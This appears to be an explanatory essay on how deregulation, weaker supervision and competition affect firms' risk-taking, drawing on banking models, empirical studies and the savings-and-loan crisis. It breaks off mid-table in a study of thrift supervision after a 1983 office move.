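# How rapid deregulation affects risk-taking by firms deploying powerful technologies

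## What deregulation is and when risk counts as excessive

Deregulation is the removal or loosening of government controls on business. In the 1970s the United States began deregulating stockbrokers' commissions, railways and airlines, and it later deregulated telephones and banks. Supporters expect lower prices, more investment and faster innovation. In industries whose failures can hurt outsiders, the worry is that firms will use their new freedom to gamble with other people's savings, health or lives. The same worry now applies to companies that build powerful AI systems.

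The question is whether firms take more risk than society would want when a government loosens controls quickly and, if so, why.

### Four policies under one name

People use the word "deregulation" for at least four policies, and each affects risk differently. Economic deregulation removes controls on prices, on entry to a market or on the lines of business a firm may pursue. According to Econlib, an online economics library, economists distinguish these controls from "social" regulation, which covers matters such as clean air and workplace safety. The best-known case is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which gave airlines freedom over fares and routes but left federal safety rules in force. Economic deregulation affects risk indirectly, because competition may leave a firm with less to spend on safety and less to lose if it fails.

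A government can also repeal safety regulation, the rules on how a firm must design, test or run a hazardous product or activity. A precaution that the law used to require then becomes optional, and a firm will keep it only if it is profitable or if customers, insurers or courts insist on it.

Weakening supervision, meaning inspection and enforcement by officials, leaves the written rules unchanged but lowers the chance of getting caught breaking them. The firms most inclined to cut corners gain the most from this.

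Finally, a government can speed up the approval of new products, or let a manufacturer's own staff make safety findings on the regulator's behalf (delegated certification). Even if the standard for approval stays the same, an examiner who is rushed or has a stake in the approval may miss a fault that then reaches every buyer.

These policies also differ in how fast a government can carry them out. *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (Velikonja, 2018) compares the routes open to an American president. A deregulatory statute usually needs majorities in both houses of Congress, though it tends to last once passed. Repealing a rule takes much the same work as making one. The agency must publish a proposal, answer public comments and justify the change, and a court may still throw out the result. An agency can reduce enforcement without any of these steps. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme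 Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to act on a violation, and the presumption generally holds as long as the agency adopts no blanket policy. According to Velikonja, enforcement fell by 70 percent or more at the federal bodies responsible for the environment, workplace safety and equal employment under President Reagan, whose administration sought to shrink the budgets of agencies it disliked.

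Nonenforcement is the quickest kind of deregulation and also the hardest to see. Deacon (2010), in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, objects to it because it hides a policy choice from the public. But agencies have finite resources, and Nielson (2017), in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, points out that some violations are so far from what lawmakers had in mind that pursuing them would be worse than silly. A drop in enforcement figures may therefore reflect better priorities rather than deregulation, and the only way to tell is to look at how firms behave afterwards.

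### Excessive risk in a worked example

A risk is excessive when a firm would not take it if the firm had to bear the whole expected loss, including losses to others. The presence of risk is not enough to make it excessive, because every useful industry causes some harm.

Suppose a company whose owners have invested $20 million can run a chemical plant for a year. The plant has a 95 percent chance of earning $10 million and a 5 percent chance of an accident, in which case it earns nothing and does $400 million of damage to the neighbours. Under limited liability, owners can lose no more than they invested, so the accident costs them $20 million. The other $380 million is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the firm, its owners and its customers.

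The owners therefore expect to gain 0.95 × $10 million − 0.05 × $20 million, or $8.5 million. Society as a whole, including the owners, can expect 0.95 × $10 million − 0.05 × $400 million, a loss of $10.5 million. The owners will open the plant even though society would be better off if they did not.

Now let the owners put in another $3 million for a safety system that cuts the chance of an accident to 1 percent.

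| Expected value, in $ millions | Owners | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant without the safety system | +8.5 | −19.0 | −10.5 |
| Plant with the safety system | +6.7 | −3.8 | +2.9 |

The plant is worth having with the system. The owners will not buy the system voluntarily, because it costs them $1.8 million more than it brings them. If the law requires it, they will buy it and still open the plant, because the plant will still be profitable for them. A law that banned the plant would lose the $2.9 million.

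The same arithmetic covers supervision. Say that the fine for leaving out the system is $6 million. If inspectors catch 40 percent of offenders, the expected fine is $2.4 million and the system is the cheaper option. If the government halves the chance of detection, the expected fine drops to $1.2 million and the owners do better without the system, though not a word of the rule has changed. (The sums leave out the profits of later years, which the owners also forfeit if the company fails. Economists call the present value of those profits the firm's franchise value, and it can make owners careful without any rule.)

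A rise in accidents after deregulation does not by itself prove that firms took excessive risks. If the accident in the example did only $100 million of damage, the plant would have a positive total value even without the safety system. The owners in the example could be well-meaning and well informed and still take excessive risks because of moral hazard, the incentive to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Insurance and government guarantees can create this incentive as easily as limited liability can.

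Oil and gas drilling in Texas is a real example of the problem. In 2001 the state began to require drillers to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets, and insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that small drillers, who had been able to escape large claims through bankruptcy, then committed noticeably fewer violations of water-protection rules, while the record of large drillers barely changed. Many small firms cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019), the study it summarises, found that most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production, whose cost to society may have exceeded its benefit, stopped altogether, as one would expect if some of the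 drilling had been excessive in the sense defined above.

### Why a disaster after deregulation proves little

A bank failure or aircraft crash a few years after a reform is weak evidence that the reform caused it. People often blame the reform anyway, sometimes correctly.

Governments often deregulate industries that are already in trouble. Jacobs (1999), who then ran the OECD's regulatory reform programme, observed in *The Second Generation of Regulatory Reforms* that a crisis tends to stimulate reform because entrenched interests lose the power to resist it. Many of the American savings and loan associations that Congress deregulated in the early 1980s were already insolvent. Trends that began before a reform can also continue after it. If accidents had been falling for twenty years, a further fall after the reform is weak evidence that the reform improved safety.

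When disasters are rare, a few years of records are also weak evidence of whether a reform raised the risk. If a type of disaster strikes once in ten years on average, the chance of at least one in the five years after a reform is about 39 percent even if the reform changes nothing. If the reform doubles that rate, the chance rises to about 63 percent, which still leaves a 37 percent chance of five years without a disaster.

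Researchers can learn more from a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions for some firms but not for similar others. They compare the change over time in the affected group with the change in the unaffected group, a method called difference-in-differences. If yearly violations fall from 100 to 95 at the affected firms and from 100 to 88 at the others, a before-and-after comparison of the affected firms would suggest that the event prevented 5 violations. Comparing the two groups suggests that it caused 7, because violations fell by 12 at the unaffected firms. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can observe that directly, so the reliability of the result depends heavily on how similar the groups were to begin with.

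Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, applied the method to toxic waste. American law makes the owners and operators of contaminated sites pay to clean them up. When a subsidiary could not pay, federal appeals courts in some regions had been willing to make its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Courts in other regions required something close to fraud or abuse of the corporate form. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which gave parents in the first set of regions more protection but changed little for those in the second.

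The sample covered 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003, with about half of the observations in each set of regions. Akey and Appel compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer equipment and process changes that reduce pollution, while output and employment showed no clear change. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, where limited liability matters most. Total toxic emissions had fallen through the 1990s, mostly because less was released into the air, so anyone who looked only at the national trend could have missed these effects.

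This is good evidence that firms take fewer precautions when somebody else will pay. It is less direct evidence about deregulation, because the court changed who was liable and left the pollution rules as they were. The plants also reported their own emissions, and they reported pounds of waste, which is not enough to tell whether the extra harm outweighed the money saved.

### The case for deregulation

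Controls impose economic costs, and some protect only established firms. Jacobs estimated that reform in several American industries benefited consumers and producers by $42 billion to $54 billion a year and cut real operating costs by 25 to 75 percent in most of those industries. Gains from innovation were usually larger than gains from running existing services more cheaply. Regulators can also give firms more choice in how they comply without weakening the goal. When the United States let polluters trade permits for sulphur dioxide, emissions fell ahead of schedule and the cuts cost an estimated $1 billion less.

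Jacobs reported that safety fears about the American reforms had not come true, "probably because regulatory protections were not reduced in reformed sectors". This is reassuring about economic deregulation when safety rules stay unchanged, but it is not evidence about repealing those rules. Jacobs, who called his paper an essay in persuasion, also acknowledged that workers in restructured industries may bear heavy costs.

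More recent claims go beyond prices and entry to growth. *Can a Deregulatory President Spur Growth?* (RealClearMarkets, 2025), an opinion piece by researchers who analyse companies' conference calls with investors, argues that President Trump's first term gave growth a large boost by lowering the risk of new rules and of enforcement.

*Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects* (Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, is the broadest test so far. It starts with about 611,000 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2025 that contained words linked to regulation and the economy. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the opening of each article and scored its deregulatory content from 0 to 1, with the top score for major federal measures. The daily index is the sum of the scores divided by the number of articles the newspaper published that day. On a sample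 of 455 articles, the model's scores correlated at 0.69 with the average human score, close to the 0.72 correlation between individual human readers. A second index, built from official federal documents, followed the first with a lag of about eleven months, as one would expect if newspapers report plans before agencies carry them out.

The economists then put the index into a statistical model of the American economy with 15 quarterly variables, which predicts each variable from recent values of all of them. After an unexpected jump in the index, output rose within four to six quarters and stayed higher for several years. Investment rose more than twice as much as output. Productivity climbed slowly to a higher level, prices fell slightly, and profits and share prices rose. The investment result held under six changes to the model. In slides from May 2026, Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello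 added evidence from about 220,000 earnings calls that firms speaking favourably of deregulation later invested more.

These results deserve weight as evidence of economic benefit, with some reservations. An unexpected burst of news gives weaker evidence of cause and effect than a natural experiment, because a government that deregulates usually changes other things too, and the model controls for corporate taxes and public spending but not for every such change. The index also pools all four policies, from open entry to reduced enforcement. None of the 15 variables counts accidents, illness or pollution, and higher profits and share prices don't show whether those harms changed. Akey and Appel found that shares in the parent companies most exposed to *Bestfoods* gained about 1 percent around the oral arguments, but part of that gain came from shareholders being spared from paying other people's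 cleanup bills.

The study's breakdown by type of control is more relevant to risk. Price controls made up 31 percent of deregulation coverage in the 1970s and about 6 percent in the 2020s. Over the same period, the share for controls on products and services, which include quality standards, disclosure and safety specifications, rose from 21 to 35 percent, while the share for barriers to entry stayed near a fifth. Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello conclude that deregulation may affect incumbents' profits and efficiency more than the entry of new competitors. If they are right, the concern that competition will push firms into recklessness applies more to the deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s than to that of the 2020s, where the more likely danger is that established firms will drop precautions the law no longer requires.

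## How competition lowers the cost of failing

The owners of the chemical plant in the example above looked only one year ahead. Suppose instead that they expect to run the plant for decades and that an accident would close it for good. The safety system still costs them $1.8 million more than it brings in during the first year, but it also cuts the chance of losing all their later profits by four percentage points. If those profits are worth more than $45 million today, the owners will buy the system even if no law requires it, because 4 percent of $45 million is $1.8 million.

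New competitors can remove this incentive. If they reduce the value of the plant's later profits to $30 million, the system protects only $1.2 million of expected profit and the owners will do without it, even though an accident would do the neighbours as much damage as before. Economic deregulation could therefore make firms less careful even when safety rules stay the same.

Economists have studied the argument most closely in banking. Banks work mainly with other people's money, their owners have limited liability, and many governments insure deposits, so depositors have little reason to ask what the bank does with their savings.

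### The no-gambling condition

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) gave the argument its standard mathematical form. In the model, a bank competes for deposits each year by offering an interest rate, then invests the money in either a safe asset or a gamble. The gamble has a lower expected return but pays more than the safe asset if it succeeds. If it fails, the bank cannot repay its depositors, the deposit insurer covers the shortfall, and the regulator revokes the bank's licence.

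The bank stays prudent as long as

one-period gain from gambling ≤ (1 − θ) · δ · V

Here θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, so 1 − θ is the chance that the bank loses its licence. The discount factor δ is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the owners now. It appears in the condition because a bank that fails this year loses its profits from next year onwards. V is the value today of staying prudent for ever, which equals one year's prudent profit divided by 1 − δ.

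In this example, a bank has deposits of 100 and no capital (the owners' own money). The safe asset earns 8 percent. The gamble earns 14 percent with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves only 70 of the 100. The discount factor is 0.9.

At a deposit rate of 4 percent, the prudent bank earns 8 − 4 = 4 a year. A gambling bank earns 14 − 4 = 10 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 4 more than the prudent bank earns. V is 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40, so the expected loss of future profit from gambling is 0.2 × 0.9 × 40 = 7.2. This loss is larger than the gain of 4, so the bank stays prudent. The table repeats the calculation at higher deposit rates.

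| Deposit rate | Prudent profit | Expected profit from gambling | Gain from gambling | V | Expected loss of future profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 40 | 7.20 |
| 5.6% | 2.40 | 6.72 | 4.32 | 24 | 4.32 |
| 6% | 2.00 | 6.40 | 4.40 | 20 | 3.60 |

The bank gambles at 6 percent, mainly because paying depositors two points more halves the profit that its licence will bring in (last column). The gain from gambling also rises a little, since a bank that fails doesn't pay the higher interest itself.

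The gamble is a bad use of the money at any deposit rate because its average return is 5.2 percent, against 8 percent for the safe asset. It attracts the bank's owners because the insurer covers the shortfall if it fails. At a deposit rate of 4 percent, a failed gamble leaves the bank owing 104 with only 70 in hand, so the insurer must pay 34. The insurer's expected loss is 6.8 a year, of which 4 goes to the owners and 2.8 is lost through the gamble's lower average return.

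In lecture notes on the model, Bizzotto (2016), in *Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000)*, solves the condition for the highest deposit rate at which the bank stays prudent:

r̂ = (1 − δ)(α − θγ)/(1 − θ) + δα

where α is the return on the safe asset and γ the return on a successful gamble. With the figures above, r̂ is 0.1 × (8 − 11.2)/0.2 + 0.9 × 8, or 5.6 percent.

In the formula, the switch to gambling also depends on how patient the owners are and how much a successful gamble pays. If the owners are less patient and δ is 0.8, the switch comes at 3.2 percent, and even the bank paying 4 percent gambles. If the law lets banks into a new line of business where a successful gamble pays 16 percent, the switch comes at 4.8 percent. New lines of business may have contributed to the East Asian financial crisis of 1997. In one view that Hellmann and colleagues describe, governments there had eroded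 franchise value by letting in competitors and lifting limits on deposit rates. They had also given banks new ways to gamble by opening up foreign-currency trading, derivatives and property lending, and had done little to strengthen supervision. When a reform does all this at once, it is hard to tell which part did the damage.

### Why reckless banks bid the most

In the model, competition depends on how readily depositors switch banks. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage by which a bank's deposits grow when it raises its interest rate by 1 percent of its current level. If every bank is prudent, they settle on a deposit rate of α × ε/(ε + 1), where α is the safe return and ε is the elasticity. With a safe return of 8 percent, an elasticity of 1 gives a deposit rate of 4 percent and an elasticity of 3 gives 6 percent. As depositors come to see banks as interchangeable, the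 rate approaches 8 percent and franchise value approaches zero.

Hellmann and colleagues show that competition can't stop at 5.6 percent, the highest deposit rate that is still compatible with prudence. At that rate a bank is indifferent between the two assets for the deposits it already has, but new deposits are worth more to it if it plans to gamble. An extra 100 of deposits brings 6.72 this year to a bank that gambles and 2.40 to one that doesn't. The gambling bank can therefore offer slightly more than its rivals, attract their customers and put the money at risk. In a free market, prudent banks must match its rate or shrink.

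The usual remedy is to make owners put in capital. Suppose the bank paying 6 percent must add 10 of its owners' money, which could earn 12 percent elsewhere. The owners now lose 10 if the gamble fails, so the gain from gambling drops from 4.40 to 2.72. But capital is expensive, so the profit from investing prudently falls from 2 to 1.6 a year, and the expected loss of future profit from gambling falls from 3.60 to 2.88. That loss is now slightly larger than the gain, so the bank invests prudently. With a discount factor above about 0.95, the requirement would reduce the expected loss by more than the gain, making gambling more tempting.

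For this reason, Hellmann and colleagues recommended combining capital requirements with a ceiling on deposit rates. The United States had such a ceiling, known as Regulation Q, until the early 1980s. It was abolished shortly before the savings and loan crisis, which cost an estimated $180 billion. Hellmann and colleagues conceded that ceilings also have drawbacks. Banks that cannot compete on interest give away gifts such as toasters and open unnecessary branches, which uses up some of the profit that was supposed to keep them careful.

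Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, modelled a market without deposit insurance and found that limited liability still led banks to offer excessive deposit rates when competition was intense and a failure did great harm to outsiders. Flat-price insurance made the problem worse, because a risky bank paid no more for cover than a safe one. When the premium rose with the risk, deposit rates and failures fell below their level in the uninsured market, which fits the behaviour of the Texas oil drillers who had to buy insurance. Rates could still be too high, however, because even correctly priced insurance covers only depositors, and a collapse that spreads to other banks or interrupts payments harms other people too.

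### Evidence that lost profits make banks riskier

The United States had insured deposits at a flat price for about fifty years before serious trouble began in the early 1980s, even though banks had been tempted to gamble throughout. To explain the delay, Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that limits on competition had kept bank charters valuable, and that banks took more risk once competition eroded that value.

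Keeley tested whether a fall in charter value led banks to hold riskier assets and keep less capital. He studied 85 large American bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) from 1970 to 1986, comparing them over time and with one another. According to Hellmann and colleagues, he found a direct relationship among reforms that increased competition, the decline in charter value and the rise in bank failures during the 1980s.

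Later work on the years 1986 to 1994 supported the second half of the argument. In *Banks with Something to Lose*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996) used balance sheets and share returns to show that banks with high franchise value held more capital and took less risk in their portfolios. They also pointed out that franchise value can come from efficiency and good relationships with borrowers, as well as from protection from competitors. A bank can keep its efficiency and its relationships after a market opens.

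These comparisons rely on a flawed measure of franchise value. Keeley and several of those who followed him used the market value of a bank's assets divided by their book value. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, observed that this ratio also includes the value of the government's guarantee, which is worth most to the riskiest banks. A high ratio can therefore mean either that a bank has a profitable future or that it is gambling at public expense. Some measures of risk are also flawed. Bad loans, for example, reduce a bank's share price, which may by itself explain why they are linked to a low market value. Gan also noted that some later studies found the relationship in certain periods and not in others.

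Gan's study looked at Texas thrifts, savings institutions that lent mainly for home mortgages. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a federal tax reform made property less attractive to investors. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. The thrifts had caused neither event, but the crash wiped out the profits on their existing business. Theory predicts that thrifts with good prospects will then cut their risks to survive, while those with poor prospects will gamble everything on a recovery.

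Gan used two measures of risk that reflect a manager's choices rather than luck. One was direct investment in property. These investments were small, but a thrift that put perhaps $1,000 into a partnership with a developer would typically then lend the project far more. The other was brokered deposits, large bundles of savings that brokers collect from across the country. Thrifts had to offer high rates to attract them and then invest in risky assets to cover the interest.

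| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Rest of US, 1984 | Rest of US, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

The thrifts also became less alike, as the theory predicts. The gap in brokered deposits between thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 11.8 to 24.4 percentage points in Texas and stayed at about 2.9 points elsewhere.

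To find out who was gambling, Gan estimated how profitable each thrift would have been in 1984 from the number of thrifts in its town and other characteristics. City thrifts with more local rivals earned less. City thrifts with lower estimated profits were more likely to increase their property investments or to fail by 1987. The pattern for brokered deposits was weaker and became statistically clear only after further adjustments. Gan found neither pattern among rural thrifts, most of which had no local rival and seem not to have been affected by the property crash.

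This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons, because the shock came from outside and the risks were deliberate. But rivals were not assigned to towns at random, and Gan's first step explained only 6 percent of the variation in profits among city thrifts. The thrifts in the sample were also unusually free to gamble, since Texas law gave them wide investment powers and examiners seldom visited. And the sudden change was a property crash rather than a deregulation. The Texas record best supports the claim that firms with little future profit gamble more once they are in trouble.

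In the late nineteenth century, American law required anyone opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people to have twice as much equity as in a smaller town. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used this threshold as a natural experiment to isolate the effect of competition. Towns slightly above the threshold should differ little from towns slightly below it, except in how hard it was for a new bank to enter.

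Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. This extra risk did not depend on federal deposit insurance, which did not exist at the time. That agrees with the model of Matutes and Vives. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* and reproduced the results apart from one minor discrepancy. The findings mostly held under other methods, though they depended partly on which cities the sample included and which factors the analysis controlled for.

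Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that lower entry barriers cause bank failures. It doesn't show whether the additional risk was excessive, because the same banks also financed additional growth, and a count of defaults can't show whether that growth was worth the losses to depositors and others.

### Why competition can also make banks safer

The model of Hellmann and colleagues leaves out the people who borrow from banks. *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicolò, 2005) includes them and reaches the opposite conclusion. Banks with little competition charge more for loans. Borrowers, like banks, have limited liability, so a borrower who must hand most of the profit from a sound project to the bank has more reason to try a risky one.

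Suppose a firm borrows 100 for a project that is certain to return 120. It could instead choose a project that returns 122.5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. If the bank charges 8 percent, the safe project leaves the firm with 12 and the risky one with an expected 0.8 × 14.5 = 11.6, so the firm chooses the safe one. If the bank charges 12 percent, the safe project leaves 8 and the risky one an expected 8.4, so the firm chooses the risky one. More competition between banks lowers the loan rate, which in this model makes both borrowers and banks safer.

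Both theories explain risk-taking through incentives, but the bank chooses the risk in Hellmann and colleagues' model, while the borrower chooses it in Boyd and De Nicolò's. Real banks and borrowers both make such choices, so neither theory can settle the question alone.

Boyd and De Nicolò's model assumes that all loans succeed or fail together. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, consider the more realistic case in which some borrowers default while others keep paying, and the interest from those who pay helps cover the losses. Lower loan rates then reduce defaults, but they also reduce the interest available to cover losses.

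The second effect can be large. Suppose a bank has no capital, pays its depositors 4 percent, and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. If it charges 12 percent on its loans, it can survive defaults on about 7 percent of them. If competition forces the rate down to 6 percent, defaults on 2 percent would make it insolvent. The lower rate makes the bank safer only if defaults fall by enough to offset the smaller margin.

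Martinez-Miera and Repullo concluded that the risk of bank failure can follow a U-shape as the number of banks increases. When a market moves from one bank to a few, loan rates fall sharply from a high level, borrowers become more careful and banks become safer. In a crowded market, further entry mostly reduces the interest that covers losses, and the risk of failure rises again.

The best-known evidence in favour of freer banking comes from the removal of limits on branches. In 1975 only 14 American states let banks open branches throughout the state, and 12 banned branches completely. By the end of 1992 all but three allowed statewide branching. The states acted in different years, so *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1999) could compare costs and losses before and after each reform while allowing for national booms and recessions and for lasting differences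 between states.

They estimated that bad loans written off in a typical state would have averaged 1.2 percent of all loans between 1978 and 1992 if no state had allowed statewide branching or let in banks from other states. With statewide branching everywhere, the figure would have been 0.6 percent. Operating costs would have fallen from 3.5 to 3.3 percent of assets, and the average interest rate on loans from 11.5 to 11.1 percent. Some of their other methods gave a much smaller but still clear drop in loan losses.

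Banks do not seem to have achieved this simply by refusing risky customers, since Jayaratne and Strahan found no fall in credit-card or commercial lending, the two riskier kinds of loan they looked at. They favor the explanation that the old limits had stopped well-run banks from growing. Once the limits were gone, banks with higher profits and fewer bad loans took market share from weaker ones. Production among the Texas drillers also moved to firms with better records, though the cause there was a new requirement rather than the removal of an old one.

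Jayaratne and Strahan's results for letting in banks from other states are less convincing. Write-offs seemed to fall further, to 0.4 percent, but the improvement disappeared once they controlled for economic conditions in each state. Most states had let these banks in at about the same time, often in good years for banking, which made it hard to separate the effect of the reform from that of the recovery.

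### How far the findings fit together

Differences in how each reform affected profits explain part of the disagreement. The franchise-value argument applies only if competition reduces the future profits of the banks that remain. After branching reform, Jayaratne and Strahan found no change in the interest that banks paid depositors, and banks' profitability was steady or slightly higher because costs had fallen by at least as much as loan rates. Well-run banks had gained a larger market and had, if anything, more to lose, so the argument gives no reason to expect them to take more risk. The effect of economic deregulation on risk may thus depend on whether it frees efficient firms to grow or mainly forces all firms to accept thinner margins.

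The effect also depends on how much competition a market already has. Many local banking markets under the old branching laws had few competitors, which would put them on the side of the U where more competition reduces risk. For thrifts in Texas cities that had to bid for deposits against the whole country, more competition was more likely to increase risk.

A reform can also make the banking system safer while making individual banks riskier. Studies of the Great Depression had found that states that allowed branches had lower rates of bank failure, yet banks with branches were more likely to fail than those without. To explain this, Carlson and Mitchener examined national banks in the 1920s and 1930s in *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* and proposed that branching increased competition and drove weak banks out. This could leave a state with sounder banks overall,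 even if having branches did not make a bank safer.

That benefit depends on weak firms leaving the market. Hellmann and colleagues assumed that a regulator inspects every bank at the end of each year and closes any that cannot repay its depositors. If officials let insolvent banks stay open, the owners have already lost their stake, so they have almost nothing more to lose by gambling. Competition then creates more weak firms without removing them, and healthy banks must bid for deposits against rivals that have little reason to be careful.

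The findings still partly conflict, because Keeley studied the same country as Jayaratne and Strahan in overlapping years. Jayaratne and Strahan cite his work as evidence that, if anything, banks took more risk after the limits on their location were lifted. Both findings could be correct if individual banks took more risk while business shifted towards the better lenders, but a collapse in franchise value is hard to reconcile with steady or rising profits. Franchise value may have fallen before the law changed. Jayaratne and Strahan describe how cash machines and money-market funds had already exposed banks to competition for deposits, which left them with less reason to lobby for the old protections. In that case, falling franchise value helped to bring about deregulation, and Keeley's results would be better evidence that thin profits are dangerous than that deregulation is.

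The nineteenth-century results are even harder to reconcile with the branching results, because easier entry led to more bank defaults while wider branching led to fewer bad loans. The entry reform made it cheaper to start a bank, whereas the branching reform let existing banks branch more widely. The outcomes also differ, since a bank with few bad loans can still fail if its margins are thin. These differences might explain the contrast, but none of the studies tests this.

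Across the wider research on banks, the average measured effect of competition on stability is close to zero. Competition may hardly matter, or it may raise risk in some markets and lower it in others. The U-shaped theory predicts the second, but it does not specify the number of competitors at which the effect reverses. A government opening a market therefore cannot use the theory to tell whether more competition will raise or lower risk.

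## What firms do when inspectors or rules disappear

### How inspection deters

When future profits are too small to keep a firm careful, a government can still deter carelessness with fines. In the chemical plant example, the $6 million fine is enough as long as inspectors catch at least 30 percent of offenders, because 30 percent of $6 million is the $1.8 million that the owners gain by leaving out the safety system. The owners would keep the system if detection fell from 90 to 40 percent, but would drop it if detection fell to 25 percent. Precautions cost some firms more than others, so compliance across an industry is likely to decline gradually as inspections become rarer.

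In principle, the government could employ fewer inspectors and raise the fine. At a detection rate of 20 percent, a $9 million fine would deter the plant's owners. But a company with only $5 million left cannot pay $9 million, so its expected fine is at most $1 million and it will break the rule. Someone therefore has to discover what such a company is doing and stop it.

Bank supervisors do more than enforce written rules. They judge whether borrowers are likely to repay, press directors to change course and help decide when a failing bank must close. Much of the risk they discourage is legal, so cutting supervision can remove limits on risk-taking that the written rules don't impose.

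### The savings and loan crisis

The American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s involved looser rules, insured deposits and weak supervision, and people still disagree about which of them did the damage. It began with losses that regulation had helped to cause. *Judging the 1991 Reform Effort* (England, 1991) describes how the law had required thrifts to put most of their money into 30-year, fixed-rate mortgages on property within 50 miles of their home offices. They funded these mortgages with savings accounts that customers could usually empty on demand. When interest rates rose in the 1970s, thrifts had to pay more for new deposits while their old mortgages earned the same. A thrift that had lent at 6 percent and now had to pay 9 percent for deposits would lose $3 a year on every $100. By 1980, England reports, the industry's net worth was minus $110 billion at market values.

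Congress responded by giving thrifts more freedom. A 1980 law began to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates, and the Garn–St Germain Act followed in 1982. The two laws let thrifts put up to 40 percent of their assets into commercial property loans, lend more freely for land purchases and construction, and invest up to 3 percent in subsidiaries that could do business the thrift itself could not, such as housing development (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*). Most managers had no experience in these markets. The loans were also known to be risky. Until 1980, thrifts had to hold net worth of 7 or 8 percent against them, compared with 3 percent against single-family mortgages, but that requirement was removed just as thrifts gained the new powers.

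Officials let hundreds of insolvent thrifts stay open. Their owners, who had no equity left to lose, could offer high interest rates to attract more insured deposits and then put the money into risky property investments.

Many of the bets failed, above all in depressed regions such as Texas. Kroszner and Strahan (2014), in *Regulation and Deregulation of the US Banking Industry*, describe how Congress then reversed course. It put $10.8 billion into the thrifts' insurance fund in 1987, then added more money in 1989 and restricted what thrifts could do. In 1991 it introduced insurance premiums that rose with risk and required "prompt corrective action" against poorly capitalised institutions, which made it harder for officials to keep them open.

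England, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the disaster was caused by government rules rather than deregulation. She says the rules bankrupted thrifts by forcing them to bear interest-rate risk and lend only in one area. Deregulation came after the damage, in her view, and healthy thrifts needed it to survive. She argues that insolvent thrifts could abuse their new powers only because deposit insurance kept them supplied with money and officials would not close them. The drop in loan losses after branching reform fits her criticism of the geographic limits.

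England's account of how the crisis began is convincing, but deregulation probably contributed to what followed, because the new powers, the insurance and the delay in closing thrifts worked together. The new powers would have done less harm in a solvent industry, and insolvent thrifts would have had fewer ways to gamble if the law had limited them to home mortgages. Finding out how much supervision mattered requires comparing thrifts that had the same powers and insurance but different supervisors, which a badly planned office move made possible.

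### The move from Little Rock to Dallas

Kandrac and Schlusche published their final study of this move as *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). The figures below come from their 2017 version and a fuller 2018 draft.

At the time, two separate groups of officials in the Federal Home Loan Bank system oversaw American thrifts. Examiners worked for the head office in Washington and mostly checked thrifts' accounts for technical violations. Supervisors worked for the twelve regional banks. They visited thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and told their boards to correct problems.

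In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved its headquarters from Little Rock to Dallas. Texas had lobbied for this since the 1950s, and the official reason was that Dallas had better transport links. The move was unrelated to the condition of the region's thrifts. It took place only a few months after its approval and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned. Only two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the crisis, each supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts.

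Most examiners stayed at first, but examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent, and many visits lasted part of a day instead of several days. At the end of 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff cuts as part of President Reagan's drive for smaller government, and the cuts slowed the hiring of replacements. Oversight stayed weak for about two years.

About 170 thrifts in the district had federal charters. They followed the same rules on capital and investments as federal thrifts elsewhere, so Kandrac and Schlusche could use difference-in-differences to isolate the effect of supervision. They measured the share of each thrift's assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and the subsidiaries described above. In the year before the move, this share moved in parallel inside and outside the district. After the move, it rose sharply inside the district and hardly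 changed elsewhere.

The table shows how much larger the increase was in the first group of each comparison, in percentage points of total assets, between the end of 1983 and mid-1985. The last column allows for differences in local economies and in the thrifts themselves.

| Comparison | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| District vs federal thrifts in the rest of the US | 5.0 | 3.3 |
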